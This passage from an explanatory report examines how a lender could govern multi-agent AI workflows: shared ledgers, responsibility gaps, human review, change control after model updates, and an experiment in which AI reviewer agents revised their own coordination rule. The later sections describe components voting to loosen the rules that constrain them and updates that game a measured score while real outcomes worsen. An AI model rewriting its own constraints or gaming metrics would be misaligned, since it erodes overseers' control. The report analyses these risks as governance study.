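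### What a shared ledger adds

A distributed ledger is a log that several computers hold in identical copies. It has an advantage over a signed log only if different organisations run those computers. The lender holds the key to a log it signs itself, so it could sign an altered version later. If its auditor and two other banks hold copies, the lender can't change an old entry without their noticing. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) makes the same point about append-only logs, which can reveal tampering but still require outsiders to trust the operator if it runs the whole log.

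Kurz and Magg (2025), in *Compliant AI Infrastructure for Regulated Finance*, propose a ledger-based design for financial firms in Germany, Austria and Switzerland. They first published it in August 2025 and reposted it in September 2026. The design has separate tiers for institutions and consumers, and works in five steps:

1. Software labels each relevant legal provision as a prohibition or an obligation, and each output as internal or external.
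2. A rule engine uses the labels and the firm's current policies to choose which checks apply.
3. One agent handles simple internal tasks, while a committee of specialist agents handles riskier ones.
4. A compliance agent blocks any external output that breaks a prohibition or lacks required evidence.
5. The system records the decision, the reason, the checks and a hash of the evidence on the ledger.

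The documents themselves stay in the firm's ordinary storage. Each ledger entry can point to several earlier ones, so agents working in parallel don't have to wait in a single queue. Only approved organisations can take part.

The most useful records in the design may be those of checks that never ran. If an under-age client tries to buy a security, the age rule blocks the order immediately, and the ledger lists the remaining checks as "skipped by policy". An auditor can then distinguish a check that the firm deliberately skipped from one that failed or that somebody forgot.

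Kurz and Magg have not tested the design, which they call "deliberately theoretical and algorithmic." They argue that a small prototype could give misleading evidence about a full system. But they could at least use a prototype to measure delays and check whether an auditor can reconstruct a refusal from the ledger. They also acknowledge that outsiders might learn about the underlying data by linking hashes, and that gaps in the rules could let through outputs that the firm should have blocked.

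Most lenders could probably get much of the protection of a shared ledger at lower cost by keeping a hash chain and sending the latest hash to an outside auditor each day. A shared ledger makes more sense when several firms' agents deal with each other and no firm trusts another to keep the only log.

### When nobody is responsible

Perfect records may show that every participant behaved reasonably and that none could have prevented the harm. *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms* (Jiang and Naumov, 2025) studies this problem, defining a participant as responsible for a bad outcome if she had an action that would have prevented it whatever later participants did. A responsibility gap exists if a bad outcome can occur with nobody responsible. Diffusion exists if two or more participants can be responsible for the same outcome, so that each can blame the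 others.

The paper's example of a gap is an innocent prisoner seeking clemency in a US state where a board and then the governor must both agree. The board refuses, and the state executes the prisoner. The board is not responsible under this definition, because the governor could have refused anyway. The governor is not responsible either, because he couldn't overrule the board.

The lender creates the same gap in responsibility if it gives each of two reviewers a veto. Suppose the first reviewer wrongly vetoes a loan to a sound bakery. She could not have guaranteed the loan, since the second reviewer might have vetoed it, and the second could not reverse her veto. If both approve a loan to a fraudster, however, both are responsible, because either could have stopped it.

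| Rule | Sound business refused | Fraudster receives a loan |
|---|---|---|
| Either of two reviewers can veto | Nobody is responsible if the first vetoes | Both are responsible |
| A loan officer decides last and can overrule both | The loan officer | The loan officer |

Jiang and Naumov also prove how hard it is to check a procedure for gaps when a formula describes the procedure. The checker has to establish that *for every* series of actions with a bad outcome, *there is* a participant with a better action that would have worked *for every* choice by those who came later. This problem is Π₃-complete, which means that it is as hard as any problem with those three alternating layers. Computer scientists know of no method that is fast on every large case, and most believe that none exists. Even 30 yes-or-no choices produce more than a billion combinations.

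The result matters less for a small lender. If it has five components that each output yes or no, a program can check every combination almost instantly. Jiang and Naumov also cite earlier work showing that a gap is easy to find when someone has written out the whole decision tree, although the tree may be enormous. A bank with hundreds of interacting agents can't count on an automatic check, so it has good reason to keep its approval structure simple.

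The definition also leaves out what a person knew. The loan officer who makes the final decision could have prevented any bad loan, but she may have had only two minutes to decide and a misleading summary to work from.

### Naming people in advance

The lender should assign responsibility before anything goes wrong and give each person enough power to exercise it. *Governing AI execution as institutional infrastructure*, a sponsored article about a June 2026 roundtable held with Cisco, reports practitioners' warning that forcing accountability onto a single owner often places it on people least able to control the outcome. The lender could divide the duties as follows.

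| Person | Responsible for | Power she needs |
|---|---|---|
| Head of lending | The overall results of the workflow | To change or withdraw it |
| Head of credit risk | The coordination rule and its weights | To reject a change |
| Data manager | Hand-offs between components | To isolate a component that sends bad data |
| Fraud officer on duty | Lifting fraud flags | Access to the original documents |
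| Shift supervisor | Responding to alerts | To stop payments without asking permission |

The head of lending remains answerable for the whole, so that every part of it is someone's responsibility. The lender should also name a deputy for each person, since an agent can make a mistake while that person is on holiday.

Britain's senior managers regime makes this practice a legal requirement. It began with banks in 2016 and now covers most financial firms. People in the most senior roles need a regulator's approval, and each has a written statement of responsibilities. A regulator can act against a senior manager if it proves that the firm broke a rule, that she was responsible for that part of the business, and that she did not take reasonable steps to prevent the breach. Most other employees must follow simpler conduct rules, such as acting with due skill, care and diligence.

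The PRA has already applied the regime to a technology failure. In 2018 the British bank TSB moved its customers to a new computer system, which failed and disrupted their accounts. In 2023 the PRA fined TSB's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 for not taking reasonable steps to make sure the bank supervised its outsourcing properly. A bank executive who relies on an AI supplier's assurances could face a similar case. Joint test results, operating limits and records of past interventions would be her best evidence that she took reasonable steps.

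Personal accountability can make managers too cautious. A manager who fears a fine may ask for approvals that add paperwork without reducing risk, or avoid a tool that would make fewer mistakes than her staff. Requiring her to take only reasonable steps limits this problem but leaves her unsure what will count as reasonable for a new technology.

The main public dispute over who pays for AI agents' errors is currently about customers rather than staff. *Major Banks Warn Customers Could Be Liable For AI Mistakes* (Michelle, 2026) reports that large US banks are warning customers that they could be financially responsible for mistakes made by the customers' own AI agents. PYMNTS's *California Scrutinizes Bank Terms That Put AI Agent Losses on Customers* (2026) reports that the state is examining whether such terms shift losses unfairly. The banks have a reasonable argument when a customer chose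 the agent and shared her password with it. The argument would be much weaker if the bank's own agent had made the mistake, because the customer could not have tested or stopped that agent.

### What human review achieves

Many firms rely on a person to catch an agent's errors. *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (Alexander, 2026) reports that executives at the Bank of England and the FSB suggested that retaining overall accountability is more important. Experiments give some support to their doubts about this approach.

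In a 2019 study, Ben Green and Yiling Chen asked online workers to predict outcomes in two settings, including whether borrowers would repay their loans. Some workers saw an algorithm's prediction first. They could not reliably judge how accurate it was, and they did not rely on it more when it was better, no matter how the researchers presented it. They also responded to it in biased ways. The workers were not trained loan officers, so the results may overstate the problem in a bank.

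A 2024 analysis by Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues combined 106 experiments from many fields. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than the better of the two working alone. The losses were concentrated in decision-making tasks. Where people alone were better than the AI, the combination tended to outperform both. Human review is therefore most likely to help when the reviewer knows something the AI does not, such as what a bakery owner said on the phone about moving premises.

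Reviewers may also lose their skills. A 2025 study of Polish endoscopists looked at colonoscopies they performed without AI. The share in which they found a precancerous growth fell from 28.4% to 22.4% after AI became a regular part of their work. The study was not randomized, so other changes could explain part of the fall. A loan officer who only approves an agent's conclusions could similarly lose her ability to read a tax return.

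Other industries suggest ways to keep reviewers competent. Airports insert fictional weapons into X-ray images to test baggage screeners, and the US aviation regulator has encouraged airlines since 2013 to let pilots practise flying manually. The lender could adapt both ideas:

- Add files with known errors to each reviewer's queue, and measure how many she catches.
- Have her decide a random sample of applications before she sees the agents' recommendation.
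- Give her some complete applications to assess without AI.
- Limit the number of files per day, and investigate approvals that took only a few seconds.

The test files must never lead to a real payment, and the lender needs enough of them to estimate detection rates reliably. If a reviewer catches 30 of 40 errors, her true detection rate could be anywhere from about 60% to 86%. The lender could combine several months of results before judging one person, but a low rate across the whole team would be a reason to reduce the orchestrator's authority immediately.

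## Changing models and rules after approval

When the head of lending approves the workflow, she approves the versions her staff tested. Six months later, the lender may be running a newer language model, longer instructions for the pricing agent and a different fraud model, all under the old approval. Change control is the procedure for deciding which changes need new tests and approval, and for introducing changes safely.

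### How an approval goes out of date

A firm usually chooses when to update software it has installed, but it may not get that choice with a rented language model, because the supplier can alter the model, its safety policies or its servers without any visible change in the service. *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) cites a study of GPT-4 in which the share of its programs that ran as written fell from 52% in March 2023 to 10% in June. The later version tended to put formatting marks around its code, which a human reader would ignore but which stopped the code from running, so the drop doesn't simply mean that GPT-4 had become worse at programming. A document reader that began to write "$240,000 (annual)" instead of "240000" could break a credit scorer in the same way.

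One developer in *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026), a study of people who build programming agents, warns that "a model-version change may cause the whole system to regress or improve". Firms also make changes that people don't think of as model changes, such as adding a sentence to the pricing agent's instructions or connecting a new address register. The rules can change too. The OCC (2026) calls its examiner framework a living document and intends to update it regularly.

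An updated model can be better on average and still get some cases wrong that its predecessor got right. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) found such losses across several model families, and no single signal, such as the new model's confidence, predicted which cases would get worse. How often this happens also depends on the prompt. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) had models judge search results. With one prompt, upgrading from Gemini 3.7 Flash to 3.8 Flash made only 2.3% of judgements worse, but another prompt produced much higher rates for nearly every model family.

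Replacing one component also changes what the others receive. Bedi, Mlauzi and colleagues (2025), in *The Optimization Paradox in Clinical AI Multi-Agent Systems*, built teams of three agents to gather information about hospital patients, interpret their laboratory results and make a diagnosis. The team that combined the best model for each task diagnosed 67.7% of 1,190 test cases correctly, compared with 77.4% for the best team, and beat only two of the 25 other teams.

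The diagnosis agent had done well when it gathered its own information, but in the new team it sometimes received too little from the agent before it. It invented test results in 13.9% of cases, compared with 0.4% in the best team. All the patients came from one hospital and the models are now old, but a lender that buys the top-rated product for each job could have the same problem.

### When the supplier replaces the fraud model

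In the earlier example, five reviewers each wrongly vetoed 4% of good applicants and together blocked about 18.5% of them. Suppose the lender's supplier now replaces the fraud model with one that catches more forgeries but wrongly vetoes 7% of good applicants. The share blocked becomes:

1 − 0.96⁴ × 0.93 ≈ 21.0%

The total rises by about 2.5 percentage points rather than 3, because another reviewer would have vetoed some of the same applicants anyway. To bring the total back to 18.5%, each of the other four reviewers would have to cut its wrongful veto rate to about 3.2%.

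The new model may still be worth having. For every 1,000 good applicants, about 25 more are refused loans. If a good loan earns the lender $3,000, those refusals cost it about $75,000, nearly as much as it would lose on one $80,000 loan to a fraudster. The new model would have to stop about one more such fraud per 1,000 good applicants to pay for itself. The supplier can't make this calculation without knowing the lender's profits and its other four reviewers.

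An average can also hide errors concentrated in one group. If good applicants included one recently founded business in every five, and all the extra wrongful vetoes fell on these new businesses, the fraud model would wrongly veto 19% of them. The five reviewers together would then block about 31% of good new businesses, while the rate for other good applicants would still be 18.5%.

### Which changes are material

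According to Morrison Foerster, the OCC's framework suggests that a bank may document a system's permitted use and reassess its risk after a material change. The lender could reasonably treat a change as material if it might alter a customer's outcome, widen what a component can do, or undermine a test the approval relied on.

The amount of code a change alters is a poor guide to its risk. *Agents that Matter* (2026) replaced the model behind one agent at a time and found that this typically changed the team's success by only about one percentage point, with nearly half of the effects positive. Losses were larger in critical roles, such as the agent that wrote code in a programming team. Replacing the orchestrator's model had little effect on how many tasks were completed. At the lender, however, the orchestrator can release money, so a rare new mistake could be expensive even if the average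 hardly moved.

| Change | Class | Response |
|---|---|---|
| New logo on the offer letter | Minor | Record it |
| New fraud model | Material | Full procedure |
| New sentence in the pricing agent's instructions | Material until tests show otherwise | Component tests first, then joint tests |
| Lower weight on the fraud score | Material | Full procedure, with approval by the head of credit risk |
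| New payment tool for the orchestrator | Material | Full procedure, plus a separate decision to raise its authority |
| Urgent fix during a fraud attack | Emergency | Tighter operating limits now, full tests afterwards |

The emergency row follows the approach in the Federal Reserve's April 2026 *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*. Under that guidance, a bank with an urgent need may use a model before validation is complete if it considers controls such as limiting the model's use or monitoring it more closely. The guidance would cover a statistical fraud model but not the agents around it.

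*Recursive Governance* (2026) proposes a stricter rule for supplier updates, under which the lender suspends an agent as soon as its language model changes and reinstates it only after new validation. The rule allows no waivers for agents in the paper's first two risk tiers. This closes a gap, because a supplier's release does not trigger the lender's own change process. But it could leave the lender without a document reader whenever the supplier updates the model, so it is practical only with a tested fallback.

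### From a proposed change to full release

Someone outside the team that wants the change should classify it, since that team has a reason to call it minor. The lender also has to know when something has changed. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) recommends pinning, which means asking the supplier for a fixed version of the model instead of the latest one. It also recommends canary tests, a small set of cases that reveal when the model's characteristic behaviour has changed. The lender could run the same 50 old applications every morning and investigate any unusual difference.

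The next step is to rerun the component tests and then the joint tests. Chishti and colleagues propose that each firm write its own requirements for a model and test each kind of risk separately, so that a serious failure isn't lost in a good average. In their example, a programming assistant must pass more than 95% of tests on complex database code, format all its structured output correctly and commit no security violations. The lender might require the document reader to attach a period, such as a month or year, to every revenue figure.

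Chishti and colleagues tested the idea in a small trial, running 25 prompts on seven Claude models three to five times each. Code for databases and logins was fairly stable between versions, but formatted output often changed. One database function passed every test one day and failed one the next. They suspect a silent update, though with so few runs the change could be ordinary variation. They chose their pass marks by intuition.

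The joint test needs more data than the component test. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 4% to 7% in the fraud model, the lender needs about 900 good applicants for each version. To have the same chance of detecting the resulting rise from 18.5% to 21% in the whole workflow, it needs about 3,800 for each version. Both figures assume that each version processes different applicants, and fewer are needed when both process the same files. A component test therefore detects a single model's decline sooner, but the joint test can also detect a hand-off that no longer works.

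The lender then runs the new version beside the old one on live applications, but only the old version's results take effect. Engineers call this shadow running. Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Governed Capability Evolution*, tested a staged upgrade procedure on a simulated robot arm over six rounds. Shadow running revealed 40% of the regressions, which tests in isolation had missed. Immediate replacement gave a task success rate of 72.9%, but 60% of activations were unsafe by the last round. The staged procedure had no unsafe activations and a success rate of 67.4%. A bank's results could differ greatly from a robot's, but the trade-off between safety and task success is likely to be similar.

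For a multi-agent system, the lender should shadow the complete workflow with its payment and email tools disconnected. If it shadows only the fraud model, it won't see how the orchestrator responds to the extra vetoes. Even shadowing the complete workflow can't show whether customers would accept the new offers.

A staged release lets the new version decide a random 5% of applications, then perhaps 25%, then all of them. This limits the damage from a bad version, but measuring the version's performance this way is slow. With 20,000 applications a year, a 5% stage would cover only 1,000 annually, so the lender should rely on shadow running for most of its measurements.

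Throughout the release, the lender needs to be able to roll back to the old model, instructions, settings and data formats. In Qin and colleagues' simulation, rollback worked in 79.8% of the cases where behaviour drifted after activation. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* reports that rolling back a successful upgrade can cause many more regressions than the upgrade did. The lender loses the new model's improvements and may have adjusted other components to suit it. The lender should therefore test the rollback as well as the upgrade, and find out when the supplier will withdraw the old model.

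The approval record should list who approved the change, the exact versions, the test results she saw, any failures she accepted and the deadline for reviewing the decision. If the lender adopts the new fraud model, the record should state that she accepted a rise from 18.5% to 21%.

### An experiment in which the components revised their own rule

So far, employees or suppliers have made the changes. In the February 2026 experiment at Santander, de la Chica Rodriguez and Vera Díaz tested whether AI components could revise their own coordination rule within fixed bounds. They call such a rule a Self-Evolving Coordination Protocol (SECP).

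Coordination can be treated as a layer of governance because the coordination rule determines whose objection counts. In a regulated firm, the rule must also stay within hard limits and produce a decision that someone can explain.

The six designs for Byzantine consensus, or keeping computers in agreement when some of them malfunction, had to meet four fixed requirements:

- work correctly as long as fewer than a third of the computers are faulty;
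- send a number of messages that grows no faster than the square of the number of computers;
- include complete proofs that it never produces a wrong agreement and eventually produces one;
- come with an explanation of no more than 500 words.

The six reviewers had these specialities:

| Reviewer | Model | What it assessed |
|---|---|---|
| Explorer | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | New ideas |
| Validator | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Completeness of the proofs |
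| Minimalist | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Simplicity |
| Robustifier | GPT-4 | Resistance to faults and attacks |
| Proofsmith | GPT-4 | Choice and rigour of the proof methods |
| Economizer | GPT-4 | Computing and communication costs |

The reviewers answered fixed questions with "yes", "partial" or "no", worth 1, 0.5 and 0, and software turned the answers into scores. They could also veto a design or raise specific objections. After the unanimous veto had rejected everything, the researchers asked them to design a better rule together. The result, SECP 1.0, works as follows:

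1. It rejects a design if some other design scores at least as well with every reviewer and better with at least one.
2. It rejects a design that any reviewer finds much worse than that reviewer's favourite. If a reviewer's highest score is 0.9 and it gives this design 0.4, its "regret" is 0.5, which must not exceed a set limit.
3. It looks for enough support over several rounds, and requires less support in later rounds.
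4. It counts only objections that identify a concrete, checkable defect. The reviewer who raised an objection must withdraw it or acknowledge an answer to it before the design can pass.
5. It rejects any design that has not passed by the last round.

The researchers then permitted one revision. The reviewers could change settings, such as the limit on regret and the support needed in each round, but not the five-part structure. At least four of the six reviewers had to approve, the change had to pass outside checks, and the old version had to remain available. Five approved, and the revised rule became SECP 2.0. It accepted three of the six designs, up from two under SECP 1.0. The unanimous veto accepted none, and an equal-weight average accepted all six.

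Four invariants applied throughout. No rule could accept a design that failed the fixed requirements, every decision had to be fully recorded, every procedure had to end, and every rule change had to be documented and reversible.

### What the experiment can support

In a single run, language models wrote a workable rule, revised it once and left a record that people could check. This shows that the process is possible, but not how often it would succeed or whether a tenth revision would be better than the first. De la Chica Rodriguez and Vera Díaz acknowledge these limits and don't claim that the method is ready for use. The reported 50% improvement from SECP 1.0 to 2.0 amounts to one extra design.

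Accepting more designs is not necessarily an improvement. If it were, the best rule would be to accept everything, as the average did. The experiment did not independently judge which designs deserved to pass, so the third acceptance could have been a correction or a mistake. Similarly, a lender could raise its approval rate by 50% in an afternoon but not learn for a year whether the extra borrowers repay.

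The invariants protect the process more than the result. They exclude designs that fail the fixed requirements, but all six designs already met those requirements, so none were excluded. They make a bad revision visible and reversible, but they don't limit how far the reviewers can loosen the rule over many revisions. The researchers checked the invariants by inspection and did not prove that every permitted revision would preserve them. They also don't report the settings before and after the change, so a reader can't tell how much looser SECP 2.0 is.

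SECP 1.0 would also need redesigning for loan decisions. Its first two steps compare each design with its rivals, which makes sense when a firm is choosing among designs or loan offers. If the lender used these steps to compare applicants, it could refuse a creditworthy bakery because a slightly more creditworthy florist applied on the same day.

### Whether software may change its own rules

The best argument for bounded adaptation is that a fixed rule can have different effects when the conditions around it change. When the supplier replaced the fraud model, the lender turned away more good applicants even though the veto rule stayed the same. Fraudsters can also change their methods overnight, while an approval committee may meet once a month. And if every small adjustment needs a signature, managers may start signing without reading. De la Chica Rodriguez and Vera Díaz suggest that a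 lender could make fair-lending law an invariant and let the balance between risk and return adapt to the economy.

The first argument for human approval is accountability. A new coordination rule can change the outcome for thousands of applicants at once, and the head of credit risk can't answer for a rule she has never seen. In the experiment, the components that the rule was supposed to constrain also voted on how to change it. In a financial firm, even de la Chica Rodriguez and Vera Díaz want designated people to approve significant changes.

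There is also a mathematical argument against leaving the decision to an automated gate. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov et al., 2026) proves that no program can accept every real improvement to another program and reject everything else. The proof constructs an update that contains a copy of the gate and uses it to calculate whether the gate will accept the update. The update then performs badly if it will be accepted and well if it will be rejected, so the gate makes the wrong decision either way. Letting the gate decide partly at random doesn't solve the problem, even if it is allowed to be wrong up to a third of the time.

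A change to the lender's pass mark can't contain a copy of the gate, so this proof has little direct bearing on simple settings. If the list of changes and the length of the tests are limited, software can try every change and find one that raises the measured score, if one exists. Moser and colleagues' second result is more relevant. They construct a series of updates that each raise the measured score and lower the true one. Suppose the lender measures missed payments in the first 90 days. Software could keep lowering that figure by offering loans with tiny early instalments, while defaults in the second year rise. A human approver could miss this too, but she can question the measure itself, which an automated gate that only compares scores can't do.

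For a regulated lender, the stronger case is for having a person approve any change to a rule's structure, a veto or an invariant. Small adjustments don't need individual approval if a person has approved a range in advance. The head of credit risk might let software move the pass mark between 0.68 and 0.72, by no more than 0.01 a week. The lender should measure that range from the last version she approved. If it measured from the previous week's version, a year of small steps could move the pass mark by 0.52.

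Approving a range of values for a setting means little unless the lender has tested that range. If software can adjust only one setting, the lender can run the joint tests at both ends of the range and at several points between them. With ten settings, the highest and lowest values alone give 1,024 combinations, so the approver should let software adjust only a few.
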